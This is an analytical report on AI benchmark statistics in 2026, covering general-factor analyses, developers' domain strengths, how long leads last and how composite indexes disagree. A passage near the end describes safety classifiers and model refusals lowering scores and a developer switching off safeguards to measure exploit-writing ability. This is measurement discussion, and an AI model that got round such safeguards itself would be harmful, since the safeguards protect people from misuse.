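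Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, ran this analysis on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard as of 6 July 2026, using the 96 configurations (one model at one effort setting) with scores on all twelve benchmarks. The first component accounted for 79.4% of the variance, or 9.53 units out of 12 if each benchmark counts as one unit. The second accounted for 0.91 units, less than a single benchmark's worth. Zhu repeated the calculation on same-sized tables of random numbers to see how large components could get by chance. The second component exceeded 1.57 units in 5% of these tables. Only the first component of the real data was larger than chance would explain.

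*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) gives a similar figure of 75% for 156 models and ten benchmarks, though its scores also come from Artificial Analysis. Krakauer (2026) writes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that the comparable component in people typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance in cognitive tests. By this measure, AI models have more uniform profiles than people do and differ from each other mainly in overall level.

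The benchmarks behind these figures cover only part of what developers compete on. None of Zhu's twelve benchmarks tests images. One candidate did, but so few models had a score on it that including it would have cut the sample from 96 configurations to at most 66. The evidence for a general factor therefore doesn't cover ByteDance's lead in video generation or OpenAI's in image generation.

### Years of progress can hide opposite strengths

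If every developer improves quickly, benchmarks will correlate strongly even when the developers have opposite strengths. Suppose the invented developers Alder and Birch each release five generations of models, and each generation scores 20 points higher than the last in both domains. Alder always scores five points above the generation's average in software and five below it in mathematics, and Birch does the reverse.

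| Generation | Alder, software | Alder, mathematics | Birch, software | Birch, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 2 | 35 | 25 | 25 | 35 |
| 3 | 55 | 45 | 45 | 55 |
| 4 | 75 | 65 | 65 | 75 |
| 5 | 95 | 85 | 85 | 95 |

Across all ten models, the correlation between software and mathematics scores is 0.94. In each domain, progress between generations contributes 800 to the variance and the developers' specialities contribute 25, for a total of 825. Progress raises both scores, while a speciality raises one and lowers the other, so the covariance, which measures how much the scores move together, is 800 − 25 = 775. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the correlation of 0.94. The rank correlation is also 0.94. Within each generation, however, the correlation is −1, because the developer that is better at software is always worse at mathematics.

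In a principal component analysis of these ten models, the first component would account for 97% of the variance. Alder's and Birch's latest models have the same score on that component, so any differences that would help a customer choose between them are in the remaining 3%.

Real benchmark data also mixes progress with specialisation. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), another paper by Zhu, reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between capability and release date across 757 models. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a long period will correlate more strongly with one another because models improve over time. One of its benchmarks has scores for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank those two in the same order.

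Size has a similar effect. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed openly available models and concluded that the dominant factor in their scores was probably a stand-in for model size. Desai and colleagues' findings also held among models released after October 2024, so release dates cannot explain all of the agreement between benchmarks. But the open models in their full sample range from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and almost any test would rank the largest above the smallest, so size could explain some of the agreement.

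### What remains after adjusting for release date

Zhu tried to remove the effect of time by predicting each configuration's score on a benchmark from its release date alone, subtracting the prediction from the actual score, and repeating the analysis on the remainder. A model then counts as good at coding only if it is better than was typical for models released around the same time. In the Alder and Birch example, this would completely remove the differences between generations and leave a correlation of −1.

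In the real data, the general factor remained dominant, but its share of the variance that the benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The starting figure is lower than 79.4% because Zhu used a different method here, which extracts three factors and leaves out the variance peculiar to a single benchmark. The size of the fall is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a rise of 5.3 percentage points to a fall of 32.7. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the share started at 90.2% and fell by 24.1 points.

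So a model that is good for its date tends to be good at most things, and real developers are far less specialised than Alder and Birch. But adjusting for date does not isolate the differences between rivals. Developers sell large models alongside small, cheap ones, and the large ones are better at nearly everything. Part of the general factor that remains after the adjustment probably separates flagship models from budget models, or high effort from low effort, so it is little help in comparing one developer's flagship with another's.

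An analysis of flagships from a single period would be the right test, but there are too few of them. In Krakauer's analysis of eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, the first component explained 92% of the variance on four benchmarks, and the average correlation was 0.90. For the four models from September 2024 onwards, the figures were 64% and 0.43. The general factor seems to have weakened once developers began to train models to reason at length. However, with only four models, the first component must explain at least a third of the variance even if the benchmarks have nothing in common, and adding or removing one model could change the result completely. Krakauer accepts that the sample is too small to confirm a second factor.

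### "Claudiness"

Another approach is to check whether the score differences that the general factor doesn't explain depend on which company made the model. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, published soon after Google released Gemini 3 in late 2025, does this with the data behind the ECI. The first component explained about half of the variance, well below Zhu's 79.4%, probably because Epoch AI's benchmarks are more varied and include video, games and computer use. This component is essentially an average, since it gave every major benchmark a positive weight of similar size.

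The second component has both positive and negative weights. A model scores highly on it by doing better on the benchmarks with positive weights, and worse on those with negative weights, than its general level would suggest. These seven benchmarks make up over 80% of the total weight:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office tasks in a simulated company | 0.42 |
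| OSUniverse | Computer use | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Computer use | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predicting physical events from pictures | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Understanding video | −0.35 |

Models score high on this component if they are good agents but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest scores were all Anthropic's: two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The five with the lowest scores were all OpenAI's: GPT-5, o4-mini, GPT-4o-mini and two versions of GPT-4o.

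The component is statistically borderline, barely larger than the second component of random data of the same shape. Epoch AI also filled many gaps in the data with estimates based on the five most similar models, which may have made models from the same family look more alike than they are. And five Claude models are not five independent observations, since each builds on the one before. However, the calculation uses no information about who made each model, and pure noise would be unlikely to put one developer's models at one end and a single rival's at the other. This separation is better evidence that the component is real than its size is. Epoch AI takes the component as a small sign that general capability is "contingent", meaning it comes from separate work on many skills, and not "deep", meaning it comes from one underlying ability.

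Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) found a related pattern in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced the method behind the ECI. They state that a single number cannot fully describe a model. Some Claude models scored higher than the method predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software problems, and lower than predicted on GeoBench, which requires models to interpret images. Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence of specialisation. It is not independent of the Claudiness result, because they drew on Epoch AI's collection of scores.

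*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) compares 34 models from ten developers on only two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified for coding and GPQA Diamond for graduate-level science, using mostly developer-reported scores. The two scores had a correlation of 0.72, so either accounts for about half of the variance in the other. Amin then fitted a line that predicts the science score from the coding score. Google's models were on average 5.5 points above the line and Anthropic's were 6.9 points below it, so Anthropic's models were stronger at coding than at science relative to the overall trend. The 12.4-point gap between the two companies is substantial, since the typical model was about eight points from the line.

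But individual models from one developer can differ just as much. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 13.1 points below Amin's line, while its Claude Opus 4.6 was 3.5 points above it. Raising GPT-5.4 from standard to extra-high effort moved it by 7.8 points relative to the line, more than either Google's or Anthropic's average distance from it. Someone who compared Sonnet 4.6 with GPT-5.4 at extra-high effort would have greatly overestimated how much the companies' strengths differ.

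Amin also found that the five best coding models were within 1.3 points of each other on SWE-bench Verified but 9.1 points apart on GPQA Diamond. Among top models, similar scores in one domain were a poor guide to the gap in another. Part of the reason is that SWE-bench Verified had become too easy for the best models, so their coding abilities may have differed more than their scores did.

### Do several factors predict better than one?

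If profiles contain real information, several numbers describing a model should predict its score on a new benchmark better than a single average does. Zhu tested this by hiding one benchmark at a time and predicting its scores from the other eleven. The main targets were four benchmarks of economically useful work, such as professional assignments and banking procedures. Zhu compared predictions based on each model's average score on the other benchmarks with predictions based on three factors, which correspond roughly to agentic work, academic knowledge and hard reasoning in physics.

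The average alone predicted the hidden scores very well, explaining 77% of their variance, while three factors explained 81%. Using three factors reduced the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), on a scale where each benchmark has a variance of 1. The three factors also predicted better on average when Zhu hid the other eight benchmarks, so the extra information is not specific to economic tasks.

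The gain appears with ridge regression and elastic net, which add up weighted inputs, but not with random forests and gradient boosting, which combine many decision trees. With those two methods, using the three factors instead of the average raised the error by 0.23 and 0.18 respectively. The tree methods were also less accurate to begin with, and 96 configurations is not much data for them, so the results from ridge regression and elastic net deserve more weight. Even in those results, knowing a model's profile as well as its average improves predictions only a little.

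In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) reached a compatible conclusion with far more data, using individual answers from over 4,000 open models on six benchmarks. They compared several theories of what lies behind the answers. A single general factor predicted held-out answers well, with an AUC of 0.90. (AUC is the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one.) Adding a separate factor for each benchmark raised the AUC to 0.95, but these factors are specific to the benchmarks and need not correspond to broad domains such as mathematics. Many of the models are also modified copies of a few originals, so the sample is much less varied than its size suggests.

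A September 2026 extension of the ECI gives each model four capability scores instead of one: fluid intelligence (mostly abstract visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and "legacy QA" (old question-and-answer tests). It also includes nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, as if they were models. When individual benchmark results were hidden and predicted from the rest, the four-score version beat a one-score version by about 1,000 units of predictive fit, with an uncertainty of 33.

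That is a large gain, but much of it may be unrelated to differences between developers. People find the visual puzzles easy and the science questions hard, while many models show the opposite pattern. No single axis can represent both patterns. The legacy axis mainly separates old tests from new ones, and no frontier model has been tested on the benchmarks that define it most clearly.

The axes also depend on assumptions. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score, about six scores for each test-taker. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the calculation produced different sets of axes. The designers had to require that experts be at least as good as less skilled people on every axis, and to treat each new model in a family as likely to improve on its predecessor. All ten runs then produced the same axes, though four of them still placed the human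 groups and 18 older or smaller models differently. The data contains more than one dimension, but it is too sparse to show what the dimensions are without such assumptions.

Even a dimension that shows up reliably may reflect how benchmarks are scored rather than an ability. Across tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal of harmful requests, Desai and colleagues found that results tended to agree more between benchmarks with the same scoring format than between benchmarks on the same subject. If most office-work benchmarks use AI models to grade answers, a developer could appear to lead in office work when its models' real advantage is in writing answers that these graders score highly.

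### Measuring one model's strengths

Correlations and components describe a whole population of models. To show where an individual model is unusually strong, Epoch AI calculates separate versions of its index for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains the method, which rests on one formula:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. For a benchmark with a difficulty of 160 and a slope of 0.1, the formula predicts a score of 73% for a model with a capability of 170 and 88% for one at 180.

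For the general index, Epoch AI estimates the models' capabilities and the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes together. For a domain version, it keeps those difficulties and slopes and re-estimates the capabilities from that domain's benchmarks alone. For example, if every benchmark has a difficulty of 160 and a slope of 0.1, a model that scores 73% on mathematics benchmarks and 50% on software benchmarks would have a mathematics ECI of 170 and a software ECI of 160.

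A high mathematics ECI means that a model is better at mathematics than other models with the same general ECI usually are. Because the score only compares models with each other, it doesn't show whether mathematics is easier for the model than for a person. The domain versions of the ECI also can't show whether AI in general is improving faster at mathematics than at software, because the method scales every domain to rise at the same overall pace. They would still show a sudden jump by one model or a change in one family's relative strengths.

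The domain scores are also noisier than the general one. Epoch AI requires a model to score between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in the domain, and with so few, one odd result can shift the domain score noticeably. The general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI added 34 and estimated a new joint index before calculating the cybersecurity scores.

Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) applied the mathematics and software versions of the ECI to Anthropic's models in May. Most generations of Claude, including recent ones, had a higher software ECI than general ECI. Most also had a lower mathematics ECI, but this weakness may be fading, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within one point of their general scores. Claude Fable 5.1, which came out later, scored three points higher on software than on the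 general ECI in Lee's figures.

The software result is the best evidence that a developer's profile can differ consistently from its rivals'. A three-point difference for one model could easily be noise, but one that recurs in the same direction generation after generation is much harder to dismiss, especially as it agrees with Amin's results from a different set of scores. That agreement is only partial confirmation, because both analyses include SWE-bench Verified, and a developer that happened to do well on that benchmark would look strong in both.

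### How much room is left for domain leads

The leading developers are so close overall that even modest differences between domains can change who is ahead. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that on 23 October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 were level at 166 on the general ECI, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place. In Lee's figures, GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by two points. Epoch AI recalculates the whole index as new results come in, which can shift the scores of models that have not changed. Fable 5.1 has 164 in Lee's figures and 166 in Mantell and Stewart's, a gap as large as GPT-6 Astra's lead over it.

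Fable 5.1's software score was three points above its general score, and GPT-6 Astra's mathematics score was four points above its own general score. Both differences are larger than the overall gap between the two models. When this happens, each developer is likely to lead in some domains.

Departures of three or four points add little to the variance in a study of the whole population of models, because the ECI of the best models has risen by 36 points since Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. Variance is based on squared differences, so a difference one tenth as large contributes only about one hundredth as much. A first component can therefore hold 79.4% of the variance while rivals have different strengths that matter to their customers. The general factor explains very well why any leading model of late 2026 beats any model from 2024 at almost everything, but it is much less useful for telling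 which of the late-2026 models is best at software.

The differences are modest in practice. The research group METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, judged by how long they take a person. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of that length. If the same conversion holds for software, a three-point lead would let a model handle tasks about 50% longer. That would matter to a customer with difficult software projects, but a rival could match it within a few months, because the best general score rose from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025 to 166 in the autumn of 2026, more than a point a month.

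Larger leads are possible in domains that the general indexes cover poorly or not at all. Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model may have a low ECI despite being very capable in its field. ByteDance and Alibaba, for example, were well ahead in video generation in May and June without leading the general rankings. For text-based work such as mathematics and software, the evidence is consistent with leads of a few ECI points between the top developers, which is enough to decide who ranks first.

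## Why do developers lead in different domains, and how long do the leads last?

How long a domain lead lasts depends on its cause. A company that leads in software because it invested more there can stay ahead by continuing to invest. If it leads only because its model is the newest, it will probably fall behind when a rival releases the next one.

### The "deep" and "contingent" explanations

Greg Burnham, head of benchmarks at Epoch AI, describes two possible reasons why models tend to improve at everything at once. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated. A developer can improve a model only by raising that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and work on one doesn't improve the others. Models still improve across the board because customers want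 them to do many things and developers pay for each improvement separately.

AI history includes both narrow and broadly capable systems. AlphaGo was superhuman at the board game Go and could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict the next piece of ordinary web text, yet they beat specialised models at many language tasks.

Benchmark scores rise together in both the deep and the contingent world, so we can't use the general factor to tell which one we live in, but domain leads are more informative. In a purely deep world, the best general model would be best at everything, apart from noise, and no developer could be consistently better at software than its general level suggests. In a purely contingent world, whoever had worked on a domain most effectively would lead in it, and a new model could improve in one domain while staying the same or getting worse in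 another.

Recent releases count against a purely deep world. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol gained two points on Artificial Analysis' overall index but lost three on its coding index. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 57% on the command-line test Terminal-Bench 4.0, 53 points more than Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). But its accuracy on factual questions was 50%, five points lower than the older model's, perhaps because it is less willing to guess. Burnham doesn't think the world is purely contingent either, since skills surely carry over to some extent, though it is unclear how far.

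### Does training in one domain improve others?

Experiments with reinforcement learning directly test whether abilities in different domains share a common basis. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. If abilities share a common basis, practice in one domain should help in all of them.

In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), researchers trained small models either on mathematics problems with checkable answers or on ordinary chat prompts, where a second model scored the replies. Training on chat prompts improved mathematics and coding nearly as much as training on mathematics did.

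In *When Domains Interact* (2026), researchers trained models on mathematics, science, logic and puzzles, separately and in pairs. A model trained on logic reached about 97% on the logic test, while models trained on mathematics or science levelled off at roughly 30%. The researchers suspect that the models needed specific practice in logic and puzzles because these were rare in their initial training text.

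Skills carry over more easily between neighbouring tasks. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained a small model to find counterexamples, which are cases that prove a mathematical claim false. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 ordinary mathematics problems, rose from 13% to 65%. The paper credits reinforcement learning for the transfer, but the model had already reached 55% on this test after an earlier stage of imitating worked examples.

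These results fit a mixture of the two worlds. Reinforcement learning seems to bring out abilities that a model has partly acquired from its original training data. Many kinds of reinforcement learning help in mathematics and code, where that data is plentiful, but a developer has to pay for training in the specific domain when the data is scarce. Leads should therefore be smaller in mathematics and software than in unusual or specialised work.

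Frontier developers may get different results, because these experiments used small models and little training. Each run in *Where and What to Reward?* took 20 to 27 hours on one graphics processor, or the equivalent. Such short runs may only draw out what the model could almost do already, whereas a developer that trains for much longer may use up the easy gains that domains share. There is also little evidence on agents. According to *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), most open research on them trains models in a single domain and reports the gains in that domain.

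Developers' spending is indirect evidence for the contingent view. They buy a lot of specialised practice tasks for individual industries, which would be poor value if practice in coding also made a model good at legal work. Burnham considers this stronger evidence than "Claudiness", the tendency of Claude models to be better at agentic tasks than at mathematics. But he accepts that developers might buy the tasks even if skills carried over very well. He suggests testing models on something unusual that they could not have practised, and checking whether the scores follow general ability. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what the models practised, so they can't tell which tasks are unusual.

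### Where the differences come from

Training data is probably the main source of lasting differences. Kan and colleagues found that models from the same family were sometimes strongest in very similar domains on GDPx, SemiAnalysis' test of specialised professional work. Training on the same tasks would produce this pattern even in models of different sizes. Anthropic's strength in software looks deliberate, since the company has concentrated on coding agents.

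How a developer trains a model can matter as much as the subjects it trains the model on. Kan and colleagues think OpenAI's latest models are unpleasant to work with because the company used a lot of reinforcement learning and gave the models poor examples to imitate. If so, OpenAI's choices helped its models on very hard tasks and hurt them in public votes.

A developer's product strategy can make it look weaker than it is. Before Argon, Google had gone more than seven months without releasing a proprietary model above its smaller, cheaper Flash class. Mantell and Stewart put the best Flash model at 157 on the ECI in early September, compared with 166 for Argon a few weeks later. Google therefore trailed over the summer partly because of the size of the models it chose to sell.

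A better harness can produce a domain lead without any change to the model. In OpenAI's Codex, GPT-6 Astra keeps notes when a job involves more text than it can handle at once, and it can search the earlier text. Vellum points out that this helps in long debugging sessions, where a model might otherwise lose the record of why its first fix failed, though these features would help much less with a short mathematics problem.

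Release timing alone can change which developer leads. Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024. Suppose two equally good developers both improve at that rate and release a model every 12 weeks, but six weeks apart. Each new model will score 3.2 points higher than the same developer's last one and 1.6 points higher than its rival's, so the lead will switch every six weeks. A newly released model therefore needs a lead of more than a point or two to show that its developer is really ahead.

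### What a model can do and what its public version will do

Safety restrictions also affect rankings. Many frontier models run behind safety classifiers, programs that block requests and answers that might help someone cause harm. A blocked task counts as a failure on GDPx. Kan and colleagues say that blocked tasks lowered the overall scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so they also published a ranking without cybersecurity, biology and alignment, the three domains where classifiers sometimes intervene.

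If GDPx's 206 tasks are spread evenly over its eleven domains, the three excluded domains contain about 56. A model that solved none of those and 25 of the other 150 would score 12% on the full test and 17% on the reduced one. This is the most that excluding the domains could raise the score of a model with 25 successes. The real effect is probably smaller, because classifiers don't block every task in these domains.

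Leaving out the three domains did not change who was strongest overall. On 2 November, OpenAI and Anthropic models dominated the top of the ranking, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was the only other model close to them. On 26 November, Kan and colleagues again published both versions, and GPT-6.2 Astra's developer was first in each. They consider both versions defensible, because classifiers make a model less useful for some work, but a refusal is weak evidence about its intelligence. The second November version also gave partial credit for law and finance, so classifiers do not explain all the differences between the two versions.

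Restrictions matter much more in individual domains. Rivals' classifiers helped Meta's Muse Wonder Full win the cybersecurity part of GDPx on 2 November. But Mantell and Stewart reported in October that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first on the cybersecurity version of the ECI, with scores of 171, although some models' scores rest on only a few tests. Kan and colleagues think Google's Gemini 4 Neon is probably best at biology because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refuse more often.

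A developer can measure a model's underlying ability by switching off its safeguards. OpenAI did this when it tested GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The model's perfect score therefore doesn't show what an ordinary customer can get it to do.

Refusals by the model itself are harder to distinguish from inability than classifier blocks are. GPT-6.2 Astra has weaker classifiers than GPT-6 Astra, but Kan and colleagues found that it refuses some tasks that GPT-6 Astra's classifiers blocked. Customers get no answer in either case. OpenAI can turn off a classifier and retest the model, but it would have to get around the new model's training to find out whether the model could do the tasks it refuses.

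### The leaders of 2026

The table shows how the top of the ECI changed from April to November. The April and June scores are from Epoch AI's data as of 1 September, the September row for GPT-6 Astra is from Lee, and the Opus 5.5 row is from Mantell and Stewart's newsletter of 23 October. The Fable 5.2 row is from the 11 November issue of the same newsletter, by Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026). Only scores in the same row are comparable, because recalculating the index changes old scores. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 166 to 169 this way.

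| Release date (2026) | Model | ECI | Closest earlier rival | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 April | GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 161.71 | GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI), 158.55 | 3.16 |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 162.48 | GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI), 161.71 | 0.77 |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 166 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic), 164 | 2 |
| By 30 September | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 169 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), 169 | 0 |
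| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 174 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), 169 | 5 |

Anthropic's lead in June was too small to mean much. ProPakistani then reported Epoch AI's scores as 161 for Fable 5 and 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro. Another Epoch AI analysis from the summer had GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 161.29 to 161.00, so by that measure the lead had not changed hands. By September, a recalculation had put Fable 5 ahead again. The models' 90% ranges overlap almost completely, at 159.3 to 165.8 for Fable 5 and 159.0 to 164.9 for GPT-5.5 Pro.

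In September the lead changed within a day. 李 (2026), in *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分*, gives 2 September as the release date of Claude Fable 5.1, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Opus 5.5 had caught up with Astra by October. Using Epoch AI's new statistical method for comparing models, Bogaart and colleagues report a 72% probability that Astra is more capable than Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Fable 5.1.

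Fable 5.2's lead is the only one in the table that is clearly too large for timing to explain. It came out 67 days after GPT-6 Astra and scored five points higher, but at 14 points a year the frontier would have risen by only about 2.6 points in that time. Epoch AI's trend, fitted before Astra's release, predicted about 168 for early November, with a 90% range of 164 to 174, so Fable 5.2 was at the top of the range.

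OpenAI responded within about a week. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) names those models as the top two on the ECI. On Artificial Analysis' index, which uses different tests, Fable 5.2 was still about three points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November.

Individual models rarely lead for long. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led the ECI for 352 days from March 2023, but the 17 leaders after it, up to June 2026, held first place for a median of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the longest of those later leads, at 98 days.

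Developers hold first place for longer than individual models do, because a developer often replaces its own top model with a newer one. In Epoch AI's September data, OpenAI led for 216 days in 2025, from the release of o3 in April until Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November. Google led for 23 days, and then OpenAI led for another 180 with four successive models, until Fable 5 came out. Anthropic then led for 86 days, followed by OpenAI for at most 67, with Opus 5.5 tied for first during much of that time. Leads between developers may be getting shorter, but there are too few to be confident, and one of the changes in first place was the near-tie in June.

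### Mathematics and software

In less than three months, Anthropic went from leading OpenAI's best model by about 13 points to trailing it by about 10 on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. LeoDex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5* reports that Fable 5 scored 88% in June and GPT-5.5 Pro about 75%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, while Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 both scored 87.8%, according to OpenAI figures reported by Vellum.

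Anthropic led in June even though mathematics had been a relative weakness of most earlier Claude generations. This suggests that a developer can fix a weakness in an important domain, but that doing so doesn't secure a lasting lead. Tier 4 will be of little use for measuring how long OpenAI's lead lasts, since no rival can beat its 97.6% by more than 2.4 points.

The lead in software has also passed between developers, even though Claude has been relatively strong there for most generations. After Claude Opus 5 came out in July, The Decoder reported that Epoch AI had scored it 159 overall and 161 for software. Fable 5 had 161 on both. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was ahead of both Claude models in both categories. By September, Anthropic's newest model, Fable 5.1, was ahead again, three points above GPT-6 Astra on software.

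A model can be relatively strong in a domain without leading it. Opus 5 was two points better at software than its general score suggested, but GPT-5.6 Sol was still better at software because it was better in general. Anthropic's long record in software means that it usually needs a smaller overall advantage to come first there, but not that it has always been first. A mixture of the deep and contingent worlds would produce this pattern. Steady investment in software would give Claude a modest advantage there, on top of a general level that rises and falls relative to its rivals'.

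### How quickly can a developer repair a weak domain?

Google's progress in coding is a useful test of how long leads last, because agents had been a weak area for its Gemini models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February, scored about 4% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. On 30 September, Argon scored 57%, seven points behind the leader, Claude Sonnet 5.5. Carbon reached 64% on 28 October, when Artificial Analysis placed it three points behind Opus 5.5 on the Coding Agent Index. Three weeks later, Neon had caught up with Anthropic's best models on that index.

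The repair took longer than the seven weeks from Argon to Neon. Most of the improvement on Terminal-Bench was already present in Argon, and Google must have started work on it well before September. Counting from Gemini 3.1 Pro gives nine months, a better estimate of the time between a serious public weakness and a tie for the lead. The last seven points, from Argon to Carbon, may also be partly due to the harness, since Artificial Analysis ran Carbon's coding tests in Google's own Antigravity product.

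Google also improved outside coding. Between Argon and Carbon, its score on the overall index rose by nine points, and the share of factual questions it answered correctly rose by ten percentage points. On long office assignments, Carbon's rating for presentation rose by 293 points in four weeks, though several rivals still produced better work overall. Google probably combined a much better general model with extra training for agents, but outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

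A developer may also improve its benchmark scores more than its ability in the domain. Google showed that a wealthy developer can remove a large deficit on standard coding tests in under a year. But on 26 November, Kan and colleagues still judged Gemini to be decisively behind OpenAI and Anthropic in nearly all the domains of GDPx, which has much harder tasks, so catching up on the hardest work may take longer.

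### Measuring the length of a domain lead

The length of a domain lead is the number of days between one developer's model becoming the best and another developer releasing a model that scores at least as well. New models from the leading developer don't end the lead. To measure it, an evaluator has to keep the test and the harness fixed.

By this method, Anthropic's lead over OpenAI on FrontierMath Tier 4 lasted at most 86 days, from Fable 5's release on 9 June to GPT-6 Astra's on 3 September. The lead was shorter if another OpenAI model, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, matched Fable 5 in between. Anthropic's three-point lead over Google on the Coding Agent Index disappeared within 21 days of Carbon's first results, though Anthropic had already been ahead for some time.

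The measured length of a lead depends on what counts as ending it. Epoch AI counts any increase in the best score as a change of leader, and notes that some leads would be moderately longer if only statistically significant changes counted. An evaluator could instead require a 90% probability that the new model is better. By that standard, GPT-6 Astra would count as ahead of Fable 5.1 but not of Opus 5.5. Leads that nobody has yet matched are still continuing, so an average that treats them as finished will be too low.

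The size of a lead in points can give a rough forecast of how long it will last. A rival three points behind on the ECI and improving by 14 points a year would need about 78 days to reach the leader's present score. The wait could be much shorter if the rival is about to release a model, as Google was in October.

Unreleased models distort the measured start and end dates of a lead. According to Mantell and Stewart, Google gave Argon to selected partners on 30 September and to the public on 13 October. If Argon ended a rival's lead, that lead would be 13 days longer when measured to the public release, although Google's ability was the same on both dates.

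The difference was larger for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that can find software vulnerabilities without human help. Anthropic announced it in April, and according to Mantell and Stewart, partner organisations had already been using it to find and fix bugs. Artificial Analysis describes Fable 5, released in June, as the first public model of the same class. On the cybersecurity version of the ECI, Mythos Preview scored 165, three points more than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Dating Anthropic's cybersecurity lead by public releases would therefore put its start about two months late, or later still if the model was ready well before the announcement. It could also put the end of the lead too late if OpenAI privately had an equally good model before releasing one.

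Mythos Preview might have interrupted OpenAI's 180 days at the top of the general index, if the comparison includes models that the public could not use. It scored 159.2 in April on Anthropic's own variant of the ECI, according to Doroshenko (2026) in *AI Benchmark Digest*. The best public model before GPT-5.5 Pro was GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 158.55 on Epoch AI's version. The two versions may not share a scale, so a gap of less than one point can't establish that Anthropic was ahead.

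## What goes wrong when a capability profile is turned into one figure?

In early September 2026, only one of the two best-known composite indexes put OpenAI in the lead. Epoch AI ranked the new GPT-6 Astra first. Lee gives its ECI as 166, compared with 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave Astra 61 points, five fewer than Fable 5.1 and no more than GPT-5.6 Sol. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, released a day before Astra, also scored higher. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* ranked Astra eighth of 202 configurations.

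A reader would conclude from the first index that OpenAI had just overtaken Anthropic, and from the second that OpenAI's new model was no better than its old one. The indexes could both be correct, because they measure different things.

### What each index contained

Mathematics counts for much more in Epoch AI's index, the ECI, than in Artificial Analysis's. The general ECI includes the benchmarks behind Epoch's separate mathematics and software scores. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics and 164 in software, where it was three points below Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis removed its last test devoted to mathematics in January. In the version of its index in use on 3 September, mathematics was mostly covered by Humanity's Last Exam, which also covers science and the humanities and had a weight of 12%.

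Three tests of agents made up half of that version's weight, according to the list Artificial Analysis (2026) published in June. GDPval-AA, a set of professional tasks from 44 occupations, counted for 20%, a command-line test for 16%, and a test of customer support for a bank for 14%. Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on GDPval-AA and the customer support test.

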